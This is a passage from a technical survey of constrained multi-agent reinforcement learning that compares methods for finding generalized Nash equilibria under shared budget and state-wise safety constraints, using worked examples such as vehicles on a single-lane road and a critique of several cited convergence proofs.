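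With exact gradients, the method finds an $\varepsilon$-GNE within order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient steps. When agents estimate the gradients from play, the method needs order $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples, compared with $\varepsilon^{-5}$ for the best comparable method without constraints. The guarantee applies to some policy produced during the run, not necessarily the last.

Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid the inner loop by using a log barrier. In the notation of costs and budgets, each agent follows the gradient of

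$$V_i(\pi) + \eta \sum_j \log\bigl(b_j - V_{c_j}(\pi)\bigr).$$

The logarithm falls without limit as the unused budget approaches zero, which pushes the agents away from the boundary. A gradient step could still cross the boundary, so the agents take smaller steps as the unused budget shrinks. Each step leaves at least half of the unused budget, so every iterate stays feasible. With exact gradients, the agents reach an $\varepsilon$-GNE within order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for similar games without coupled constraints.

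Jordan and Kamgarpour's proof that an equilibrium can be found covers only static potential games that meet the concavity assumptions of their existence theorem. Markov games with a potential and a single state qualify because the expected rewards and constraints are linear in each agent's action probabilities, but those with several states generally do not.

| | Coordinate ascent | Proximal method | Log barrier |
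|---|---|---|---|
| Potential games covered | Markov, shared constraints | Markov, one common cost | Static, concave for each agent |
| Who moves | One agent at a time | All agents | All agents |
| Starting policy | Feasible | Strictly feasible | Strictly feasible |
| Further requirement | CMDP solver that returns feasible replies | A uniform margin in every proximal problem | A joint move that relaxes all nearly binding constraints |
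| Feasible throughout | Yes | Not in the inner loop | Yes |
| Bound with a known model | $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds | Order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient steps | Order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ gradient steps |

The proximal method requires a margin that differs from the strong Slater condition, because the agents can create it together but must do so with a small move. For example, the strong Slater condition fails in the earlier game where the cost is 1 whenever at least one agent chooses action 2 and the budget is 1/4. The proximal method's condition holds in that game because, at any policy near the limit, the agents can lower the cost at a positive rate by choosing action 2 slightly less often (author's calculation).

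Simultaneous learning also selects different equilibria. Both methods search for a point where no small joint move raises the potential within the budget. All agents have the same multiplier for each constraint at such a point, so the methods approach shared-multiplier equilibria, while coordinate ascent can stop at any GNE. In the two-action example, agents that start at $(1/2, 1/2)$ and learn simultaneously raise their probabilities together towards $(0.707, 0.707)$, the best GNE. With a barrier weight of $\eta = 0.01$, they settle at about 0.703 each and earn a reward of 3.076. The barrier weight divided by the unused budget is then 1.58, close to the equilibrium's multiplier of 1.586. From a start such as $(0.3, 0.3)$, they drift to $(0,0)$ (author's calculation).

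The experiments with both methods are small. Jordan and Kamgarpour test the log barrier on a two-player cooperative game with a nonconvex feasible set and on a five-player routing game with two capacity limits. In both games, the players' possible gains from deviating fall to zero and every iterate stays feasible.

Jordan and colleagues test the proximal method on an energy market and on a game in which two, four or eight factories choose clean or dirty production. Dirty production earns 4 instead of 2, but if any factory chooses it, all of them pay a pollution tax of 4 in the next step. A shared constraint limits how often factories choose clean production, to keep output up. The method converges to policies that approximately satisfy the constraint.

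Jordan and colleagues treat the pollution game as a potential game, citing an earlier sufficient condition, but the game fails the same test as the junction. With two factories and $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose factory 1 switches from always being clean to being dirty only when there is no pollution. The difference $V_1 - V_2$ then rises by about 10.5 if factory 2 is always clean, but falls by 16 if factory 2 is dirty only when there is pollution (author's calculation). The convergence theorem therefore does not explain the result in this game.

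### Adjusting multipliers instead

Primal-dual methods do not need a strictly feasible start, which can be hard to find. They alternate between solving an unconstrained game with fixed multipliers and raising the multipliers of violated constraints. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) took this approach for cooperative agents. Alatur and colleagues note that such methods perform well in experiments but lack theoretical guarantees.

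In the two-action example, the policies and the multiplier can cycle forever. Suppose the agents always choose the joint policy that maximises the Lagrangian, and the multiplier changes each round by 0.1 times the difference between the cost and the budget. At $\lambda = 0.98$, both agents choose action 2, so the cost is 1 and the multiplier rises to 1.03. Both then choose action 1, so the cost is 0 and the multiplier returns to 0.98. Smaller steps keep the multiplier closer to 1, but the agents still alternate between the same two policies, one of which has a cost of twice the budget.

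The result depends on which equilibrium of the Lagrangian game the agents play. For multipliers $\lambda$ below 2, in one equilibrium both agents choose action 2 with probability $1/(3-\lambda)$. This equilibrium is the best GNE when $\lambda = 1.586$, but the updates push the multiplier away from that value. If the multiplier is slightly higher, the equilibrium's cost exceeds the budget, so the update raises the multiplier further. If it is slightly lower, the update lowers it further (author's calculation).

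The problem remains even when the duality gap is zero. Alatur and colleagues close the gap by changing the reward for mismatched actions from 2 to 3. The reward is then $3 + pq$, and at the optimal multiplier of 1, the Lagrangian is 3.5 for every joint policy. An algorithm that maximises it could therefore return any policy, including one that exceeds the budget or a feasible one that is not a GNE.

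Das and colleagues show that when the agents update the multiplier from simulated play, the sequence of policies is a nonstationary Nash solution, in which the agents' policies change over time. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the result to agents with their own coupled constraints.

In the two-action example, alternating between the two policies coordinates the agents as the mediator's coin toss did and gives the same average reward of 3.5. Neither agent gains by deviating from the schedule (author's calculation). However, the budget is met only on average over rounds, and every second round uses twice the budget. That may be acceptable for emissions that accumulate over a year, but less so if each round is a separate journey with different passengers.

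To see why such a sequence can be an equilibrium, suppose that in round $t$ the multiplier is $\lambda_t$, the cost is $C_t$ and an agent considers a reply with cost $C_t'$. Since the current policy is an equilibrium of the Lagrangian game, the agent's gain is at most

$$\lambda_t(C_t' - C_t) = \lambda_t(C_t' - b) + \lambda_t(b - C_t).$$

If the multiplier starts at zero, the update rule keeps the average of the last term below a constant times the step size. The other term is never positive if the reply respects the budget in every round. If replies only have to respect the budget on average, an agent could exceed it in rounds with a high multiplier and stay below it in others. This argument then limits the agent's gain only if the multiplier stays nearly constant (author's calculation).

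Feng and colleagues apply a similar method to Markov potential games with one shared constraint, but return a single policy from a randomly chosen round. They claim that after $T$ rounds, both the expected gain from deviating and the expected constraint violation are of order $\varepsilon + 1/\sqrt T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in solving each Lagrangian game. They estimate that this requires order $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples, because there are about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds and the solver needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples in each.

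The claim about violations is false for the same reason as the claim by Chen, Ma and Zhou about correlated equilibria (author's calculation). Feng and colleagues measure the violation in each round before averaging, so unused budget in one round cannot offset a violation in another. In the two-action example, if the solver returns the policy that maximises the Lagrangian, about half the rounds exceed the budget by 1/2, so the expected violation approaches 1/4 as $T$ grows. Giving later rounds more weight, as Feng and colleagues recommend, does not help, because the later rounds alternate too.

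The error is in the last step of the proof. An earlier lemma compares the multipliers with a single fixed benchmark, but the last step uses a benchmark that varies by round, depending on whether that round's policy exceeds the budget. With a fixed benchmark, the argument bounds only the average cost.

### Two opponents with separate dynamics

Multipliers are more useful when the feasible set is convex. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies a zero-sum game in which each player's actions affect only its own state. The reward depends on both players' states and actions. The shared constraint limits the sum of the two players' costs.

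Because neither player influences the other's transitions, each player's set of possible occupation measures does not depend on what the other does. The budget is linear in these measures, so the joint feasible set is convex. The expected reward is linear in each player's measure when the other's is held fixed. If the players know the transitions and the rewards do not change, the game is of the tractable zero-sum kind described in the section on complexity (author's calculation).

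Ding and colleagues consider players who do not know the transitions and whose rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. The costs may vary only randomly around fixed averages, because no algorithm can keep both regret and violations low if the constraints also change arbitrarily.

In a zero-sum game, adding a single penalty to the common objective would deter one player from violating the constraint but encourage the other to violate it. Ding and colleagues therefore penalise both players. After each episode, both players adjust their occupation measures to improve their penalised rewards, using optimistic estimates of the transitions. The penalty multiplier then rises if the combined cost exceeded the budget and falls otherwise. The method requires only that some joint policy satisfies the constraint with slack, not that the strong Slater condition holds.

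Write $q_1^t$ and $q_2^t$ for the players' occupation measures in episode $t$, and $f_t(q_1, q_2)$ for the expected reward, which player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises. For an equilibrium $(q_1^*, q_2^*)$ computed in hindsight, Ding and colleagues define regret as

$$\sum_t \bigl[f_t(q_1^t, q_2^*) - f_t(q_1^*, q_2^t)\bigr].$$

They prove that after $T$ episodes, both the regret and the total violation are, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

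$$(|X| + |Y|)\,L\,\sqrt{T(|A| + |B|)},$$

where $L$ is the length of an episode, $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of player 1's states and actions, and $|Y|$ and $|B|$ are those of player 2. The average per episode therefore shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt T$. As in the other multiplier methods, episodes below the budget can offset episodes above it.

Players can have low regret in this sense without being near an equilibrium. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, the reward is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and there are no costs. Every policy has an expected reward of zero against the equilibrium policy of picking each side half the time, so the regret is zero whatever the players do. It is zero even if both always pick heads, although player 1 would gain 2 by switching to tails. A stronger result would bound the same sum for every feasible pair in place of $(q_1^*, q_2^*)$. If rewards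 were also fixed, the players' average occupation measures would approach a GNE (author's calculation).

### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Some goals, such as exploring widely or imitating an expert's behaviour, depend on how often an agent visits different states, and no fixed reward per step can express them. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) studies general-utility Markov games, in which each agent's utility is a concave function of all the agents' occupation measures and may also depend on the others' policies.

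The main tool is agent-wise gradient domination. If an agent has a much better reply, some small change to its current policy improves its utility at a substantial rate. So if no small change helps, the agent is playing a best reply. The Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the fixed points of a process in which every agent takes a gradient step and then returns to the nearest valid policy. This result requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. If the game also has a potential, the agents find an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps with exact gradients. If they learn from samples instead, they need order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples with a generative model and $\varepsilon^{-5}$ without one.

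Barakat and colleagues let each agent choose any policy regardless of what the others do, so their theorems do not cover coupled constraints. Gradient domination still holds over an agent's set of feasible replies (author's calculation). If a feasible reply would raise an agent's utility by $g$, every point on the line segment from its current occupation measure to the reply's is also feasible, because costs are linear in the occupation measure. Utility is concave, so it rises at a rate of at least $g$ at the start of the segment. Normalising each point gives a smooth path of feasible policies along which the agent's utility rises immediately.

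The correspondence between equilibria and fixed points does not extend as easily. If each agent returns to the nearest policy in its own feasible reply set, both agents in the two-action example can move from $(1/2,1/2)$ to $(1,1)$, which exceeds the budget. If the agents instead return to the nearest point in the joint feasible set, $(0.707, 0.707)$ is the only fixed point on the curve $pq = 1/2$, although every point on the curve with both probabilities at most 1 is a GNE (author's calculation).

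A log barrier avoids both problems, and gradient domination can replace the concavity that Jordan and Kamgarpour assume (author's calculation). At a strictly feasible policy $\pi$, let $\lambda = \eta/(b - V_c(\pi))$. The gradient of the barrier objective with respect to agent $i$'s policy is then the same as that of $V_i - \lambda V_c$, where $V_i$ is now the agent's general utility. If this gradient offers almost no improvement, gradient domination implies that no reply raises $V_i - \lambda V_c$ by more than some small $\varepsilon'$. For any feasible reply $\pi_i'$,

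$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \le \varepsilon' + \lambda\bigl(V_c(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_c(\pi)\bigr) \le \varepsilon' + \lambda\bigl(b - V_c(\pi)\bigr) = \varepsilon' + \eta.$$

The policy is therefore an $(\varepsilon' + \eta)$-GNE in both ordinary and general-utility Markov games. A full convergence theorem for potential games would also have to show that the agents reach such a policy in a reasonable number of steps. This requires that, wherever the agents are close to the budget, some joint change of policy lowers the expected cost at a definite rate. Otherwise the barrier could make their steps arbitrarily small.

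## Constraints that must hold in every state

An expected budget limits harm only on average. In the two-action example, the budget of 1/2 lets both agents take the dangerous action together half the time, and they do so in the best GNE. Discounting also gives later harm less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 0.1, a policy that always causes a collision at step 22 is within the budget, because that collision counts as only 0.098 (author's calculation).

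A state-wise constraint forbids any violation at any step. Let $h(s)$ be a function that is negative in unacceptable states and at least zero in all others. The constraint is

$$h(s_t) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } t,$$

and if the policies or transitions are random, it must hold with probability one.

Under an expected budget, an agent's feasible replies shrink gradually as the others take more risk, but under a state-wise constraint they depend only on whether the others might take the risk at all. If the two-action example forbids both agents from ever choosing action 2 together, the second agent may choose it only if the first has zero probability of doing so. When the agents share this constraint, the only GNE is for both to choose action 1. At the junction, forbidding near misses leaves two stationary GNEs, each giving one vehicle right of way, whereas the budget of 0.1 allowed a curve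 of them (author's calculation).

A state-wise constraint is equivalent to a budget of zero on expected violations. Expected violations cannot be below zero, so the strong Slater condition cannot hold, and an equilibrium may not exist, as in the earlier game with a budget of zero. But if the agents have the same reward and share the constraint, the best safe policy, if one exists, is still a GNE.

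### States that are safe but already lost

In some states that satisfy the constraint, no joint policy can prevent a later violation. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, call this the feasibility issue. Maximising reward subject to the constraint is impossible from such a state.

Suppose two vehicles drive towards each other on a single-lane road. The state consists of their closing speed (0, 1 or 2) and their spare distance, which is how far apart they are beyond a required minimum. At each step, the spare distance falls by the closing speed. Each vehicle that brakes then lowers the closing speed by 1, though never below 0. The function $h$ is the spare distance. If it would fall below zero, the game moves permanently to a crash state with $h = -1$.

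At closing speed 2, the vehicles need a spare distance of 2 to stop if both brake at once, and 3 if only one brakes. The table gives the position in each state (author's calculation):

| Spare distance | Closing speed 1 | Closing speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lost | Lost |
| 1 | At least one must brake now | Lost |
| 2 | Neither has to brake yet | Both must brake now |
| 3 | Neither has to brake yet | At least one must brake now |

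The safety value function detects lost states. For a joint policy $\pi$ and a discount factor $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1, Li and Azizan define it as

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \inf_{t \ge 0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\, h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

where the agents follow $\pi$ from $s$ onwards. The ordinary value function adds up rewards, but this one picks out the worst moment on the path. It satisfies the recursion

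$$V_h^\pi(s) = \gamma_h \min\bigl\{h(s),\ V_h^\pi(s')\bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state under $\pi$. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess converges to the safety value function, because each application shrinks the error by at least the factor $\gamma_h$.

In a finite game, the safety value is negative if the path ever violates the constraint. Otherwise it is zero, because the discounted values of $h$ are never negative and shrink towards zero. Suppose $\gamma_h = 0.9$ and the vehicles have closing speed 2 and spare distance 2. If neither brakes, they crash at step 2 and the safety value is $-0.9^3 = -0.729$. If both brake, it is 0 (author's calculation).

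The controlled invariant set of $\pi$ consists of the states where $V_h^\pi$ is at least zero. From any of these states, following $\pi$ keeps the agents inside the set forever, so they never violate the constraint. The set depends on the joint policy. The largest controlled invariant set contains every state from which some joint policy stays safe. In the example, these are all the states except the lost states and the crash state.

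### Enlarging the safe set

A single controller could find the largest set by considering all $C^n$ joint actions in every state, where $n$ is the number of agents and $C$ is the number of actions each agent has. Li and Azizan let the agents update one at a time, which requires considering only $Cn$ actions per state.

Each agent has a safety policy, which ignores reward. The algorithm computes the safety value of the current joint safety policy and puts the agents in random order. In every state, the first agent chooses the action that leads to the next state with the highest safety value, given the others' current actions. The second agent then does the same, given the first agent's new action, and so on. An agent keeps its current action if no other is better. The safety value therefore never falls in any state, so the safe set never shrinks. The algorithm repeats these updates until no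 agent can raise the safety value by changing its own policy. The result is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the agents' common payoff is safety.

That equilibrium may not have the largest safe set. Suppose both vehicles' safety policies start as "never brake". The algorithm finds safe policies for most of the states that are not lost, but not for closing speed 2 and spare distance 2. In that state, the vehicles crash at the same step whether one brakes or neither does. Neither vehicle can improve the safety value by itself, so both keep coasting and crash, although braking together would save them. If vehicle 2's policy had started as "always brake", the algorithm would have found that vehicle 1 could prevent the crash by braking too, and the safe set would have included this state (author's calculation). Li and Azizan acknowledge that the set depends on the initial policies and the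 order of updates.

### Earning reward inside the safe set

Each agent also has a task policy, which pursues reward. Inside the current safe set, the agents may use only joint actions that keep them in it. In state $s$, where joint action $a$ leads to state $f(s,a)$, these actions are

$$\{a : V_h^{\pi_h}(f(s,a)) \ge 0\},$$

where $\pi_h$ is the joint safety policy. An agent's permitted actions therefore depend on what the others do. With closing speed 2 and spare distance 3, vehicle 2 must brake if vehicle 1 coasts, but may do either if vehicle 1 brakes.

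Each round of Li and Azizan's dual policy iteration first improves the safety policies, which may enlarge the safe set. In states that have just entered the set, the task policies start as copies of the safety policies. The agents then update their task policies one at a time, each choosing the permitted action with the highest expected total reward. An agent always has at least one permitted action, its current one, because earlier agents have made only permitted changes and the safe set never shrinks. Outside the set, where the agents have no known way to stay safe, the task policies copy the safety policies.

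Li and Azizan prove that this process converges to a GNE in which no agent can raise the common reward by changing its task policy while keeping the joint policy inside the safe set. They call this "person-by-person" optimality. The theorem covers cooperative games with deterministic transitions and finitely many states and actions, and it assumes exact calculations.

The theorem defines permitted deviations by the safe set that the algorithm found, which may be smaller than the largest safe set. If the game starts inside the set it found, the result is also a GNE under the original constraint $h(s_t) \ge 0$ (author's calculation). To see why, suppose one agent could leave this set by itself and still avoid every violation. The other agents follow their safety policies outside the set, so the deviating agent would have found a safe path from a state where, by the safety equilibrium, no agent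 can find one alone. The contradiction holds even if the path later re-enters the set, because all the agents could then follow their safety policies and remain safe.

The agents may still miss the best joint policy. Suppose the vehicles earn a common reward equal to the distance they close at each step, minus 0.1 whenever vehicle 1 brakes and 0.5 whenever vehicle 2 brakes. They start with closing speed 2 and spare distance 3, and $\gamma = 0.9$. In the best safe policy, vehicle 1 brakes in each of the first two steps, for a discounted total of 2.71. If vehicle 2 brakes instead, the total is only 1.95, but this is also a GNE because vehicle 2 cannot stop braking without causing a crash, and if vehicle 1 brakes as well, the vehicles stop sooner and earn less. The algorithm stays at this equilibrium if it starts with vehicle 2 always braking and vehicle 1 never braking (author's calculation).

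Li and Azizan extend the results to random transitions by using the worst next state with positive probability. This can make the constraint impossible to satisfy. If the brakes have even a small independent chance of failing at each step, they might fail at every step until the vehicles crash, so no policy can guarantee the constraint from any state in which the vehicles are approaching each other (author's calculation). For risks that no policy can eliminate, a limit on expected harm or on the probability of a violation is more useful.

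### Tests of the deep-learning version

For robots with continuous movements, Li and Azizan's MADAC (multi-agent dual actor-critic) algorithm replaces the tables of values and policies with neural networks. The agents can no longer check every action, so each has a Lagrange multiplier that penalises actions with a negative predicted safety value. They learn the safety and task policies together because safety values learned in advance could be inaccurate in the states the task policies later visit. Li and Azizan say that MADAC does not, in general, keep the strict convergence guarantee.

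The experiments use three simulated robots that must move forward as fast as possible. The agents are groups of joints in the same robot, and all have the same reward.

| Robot | Agents × joints each | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2×3 and 3×2 | Torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3; speed at most 2.5 |
| Walker2D | 2×3 and 3×2 | Torso height between 1.0 and 1.8; speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant | 2×4 and 4×2 | Torso height between 0.2 and 1.0; limited tilt; no contact with zigzag walls |

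The comparison includes two algorithms that ignore constraints, HAPPO and HASAC, and two designed for expected-cost constraints, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Each runs with five random seeds in each of the six environments. Li and Azizan report training curves with 95% confidence intervals instead of a table of final scores. HAPPO and HASAC violate the limits heavily in every environment. MADAC gets much higher reward than the two safe baselines, and by the end of training its violations are about as low or lower. MAPPO-Lagrangian is about as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but less safe on the other two robots, while MACPO does not reach zero violations even on HalfCheetah. On Ant, MADAC gets about as much reward as HASAC with far fewer violations.

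Some of the difference in reward may come from the underlying learning method. MADAC builds on HASAC, which reuses old experience, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian builds on PPO, which learns only from recent experience. On Ant, HASAC also gets much higher reward than HAPPO, another PPO-based method. The experiments measure reward and violations but do not check whether any agent could do better by safely changing only its own policy, so they do not test whether the learned policies are close to a GNE.

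### Plans that react and plans that don't

Control engineers often know the equations of motion and can calculate an equilibrium directly. They distinguish open-loop strategies, which fix the whole sequence of actions at the start, from feedback strategies, which set each action according to the current state, as the stationary policies in earlier sections do. In a GNE of either kind, no agent gains by switching to another feasible strategy of the same kind while the others keep theirs. For a feedback GNE, control theorists usually require this to hold from every state the game could reach.

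The choice between open-loop and feedback strategies affects which deviations are feasible. Suppose the two vehicles have closing speed 1 and spare distance 2, and vehicle 1 is supposed to brake at once. Vehicle 2 then doesn't need to brake, so its open-loop plan is never to brake. If vehicle 1 also never brakes, they crash, so this deviation is not feasible. But if vehicle 2 uses a feedback strategy that brakes when the spare distance falls to 1, vehicle 1 can keep going without braking and they won't crash (author's calculation). With feedback strategies, an agent can therefore rely on the others to satisfy the safety constraint.

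A limit that applies at every step also needs more multipliers than an expected budget, which needs only one for each agent. The limit is a separate inequality at each step, with its own multiplier. An agent's multiplier might be large at step 3, when two vehicles are close together and extra room would help it, and zero at step 20, when they are far apart.

Mohapatra (2026), in *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints*, works out these conditions for games that never end. The state $x_k$ and the players' actions $u_k^j$ are lists of numbers that satisfy

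$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + \sum_j B^j u_k^j, \qquad M^i x_k + \sum_j N^{ij} u_k^j + r^i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $A$, $B^j$, $M^i$ and $N^{ij}$ are fixed matrices and $r^i$ is a fixed vector. Each player $i$ minimises a quadratic cost summed over all steps and must satisfy its own list of inequalities. An open-loop GNE has to satisfy a system of equations and inequalities that links three things at every step: the state, the effect of a change in the state on each player's future cost, and each player's multipliers, which must satisfy complementary slackness.

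For the converse, Mohapatra assumes, among other things, that each player always has a feasible reply and could steer the state to zero on its own. A solution of the system then gives an open-loop GNE if the squares of each of the three quantities have a finite sum over time.

The system has infinitely many unknowns, so Mohapatra looks for equilibria in which every multiplier is zero from some step $K$ onwards. From then on, the players follow an unconstrained equilibrium that brings the state to zero. The only unknowns left are the multipliers before step $K$, which solve a finite linear complementarity problem, where each multiplier or the slack in its constraint must be zero. One must then check that the later steps satisfy the constraints strictly. Only finitely many steps need checking, since the state shrinks towards zero, where every constraint has slack. Because the right $K$ is not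 known in advance, one must increase it until the conditions hold.

The example is a platoon of five vehicles that update their controls every 0.1 seconds. The leader aims for a speed of 30, and each follower tries to match the speed of the vehicle ahead and keep a set distance behind it. Gaps must be at least 10, speeds must stay between 25 and 35, and control inputs between −2 and 2. Every vehicle is responsible for all the gaps and speeds in the platoon, but only for its own control input. The platoon does not meet the assumption that each player can steer the whole state, so Mohapatra first gives every vehicle a fixed local controller, and the players choose corrections to it.

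With $K = 55$, all the speeds converge to 30 without violating any limit. Mohapatra finds two equilibria from the same starting state. One has positive multipliers at steps 45 and 46, so the calculation with $K = 45$ finds only the other. Solving for one value of $K$ therefore does not reveal every equilibrium, and the vehicles would still have to agree on which one to follow. Because the strategies are open-loop, the planned corrections also do not change if a vehicle brakes unexpectedly. Mohapatra leaves feedback GNEs in these games for future work.

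### Staying safe during the search

The players may also have to satisfy the constraints while they are still looking for an equilibrium. Companies adjusting their output, or users adjusting their data rates on a shared link, put each trial decision into practice. Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, study static games in which players continuously adjust their decisions and share linear constraints $Gx \le H$, where $x$ lists all the decisions.

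Their method limits how quickly the players may use up slack. If $\sigma = H - Gx$ is the slack, the adjustments must satisfy

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,\sigma$$

for a chosen constant $\alpha > 0$. The slack can then shrink at most exponentially, so it never becomes negative. This is a control barrier condition. Far from the limit, the players may approach it quickly, and at the limit they may not move any closer.

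Each player moves in the direction that lowers its own cost, and a multiplier for each constraint corrects that direction. At every moment, the players choose multipliers that satisfy the barrier condition while keeping the corrections small. They also exchange information with neighbours in a communication network, which brings their multipliers into agreement. The process therefore ends at a shared-multiplier equilibrium.

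Take the earlier game in which two agents want $x = 1$ and $y = 1/2$ but must keep $x + y \le 1$. For simplicity, let them use a common multiplier $\lambda$ from the beginning. With $\alpha = 1$, the barrier condition requires $\lambda \ge (1 + \sigma)/2$, and the agents use the smallest such value. Starting from $(0,0)$, they follow the path

$$x = \tfrac34 - \tfrac12 e^{-t} - \tfrac14 e^{-2t}, \qquad y = \tfrac14\,(1 - e^{-t})^2.$$

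The slack is $e^{-t}$, so the agents approach the limit without crossing it. They converge to $(3/4, 1/4)$, the equilibrium with equal multipliers (author's calculation).

Meng and colleagues prove convergence from any feasible start when the game is strongly monotone. The constant $\alpha$ must exceed $\theta^2/4\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how strongly monotone the game is and $\theta$ bounds how quickly the players' incentives change with their decisions. If $\alpha$ is too small, the barrier may restrict the players too much for the proof to work. In a second version, players see only their neighbours' decisions and estimate the rest. The constraints still hold throughout, but the required $\alpha$ also depends on the network.

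In a simulation, four companies sell to three markets with limited capacity. A standard primal-dual method exceeds a limit at first, then returns to the feasible set, while both versions of the barrier method stay within the limits. Meng and colleagues also start their method and a log-barrier method exactly at the equilibrium. The log-barrier method temporarily moves away because its penalty changes the players' objectives, but the control-barrier method stays there.

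A further extension covers players with momentum, such as vehicles that control their acceleration. The theorem as worded requires only the starting positions to be feasible, which is not enough. Two vehicles exactly at a shared limit and moving outwards will break it immediately, whatever they do next. The proof needs a condition on the starting speeds as well. For players that control acceleration, it is

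$$G\bigl(x + \tfrac{1}{\alpha_1}\dot x\bigr) \le H,$$

where $\dot x$ lists the speeds and $\alpha_1$ is another positive constant in the method (author's calculation). On the single-lane road, this would limit the closing speed to $\alpha_1$ times the spare distance and so exclude the lost states if $\alpha_1$ is small enough for the brakes.

Meng and colleagues leave nonlinear constraints and discrete time steps as open problems, and both matter for Markov games. The constraint $pq \le 1/2$ in the two-action example is nonlinear, and that game is also not monotone. With discrete steps, an agent can jump over a limit that it would have approached gradually in continuous time.
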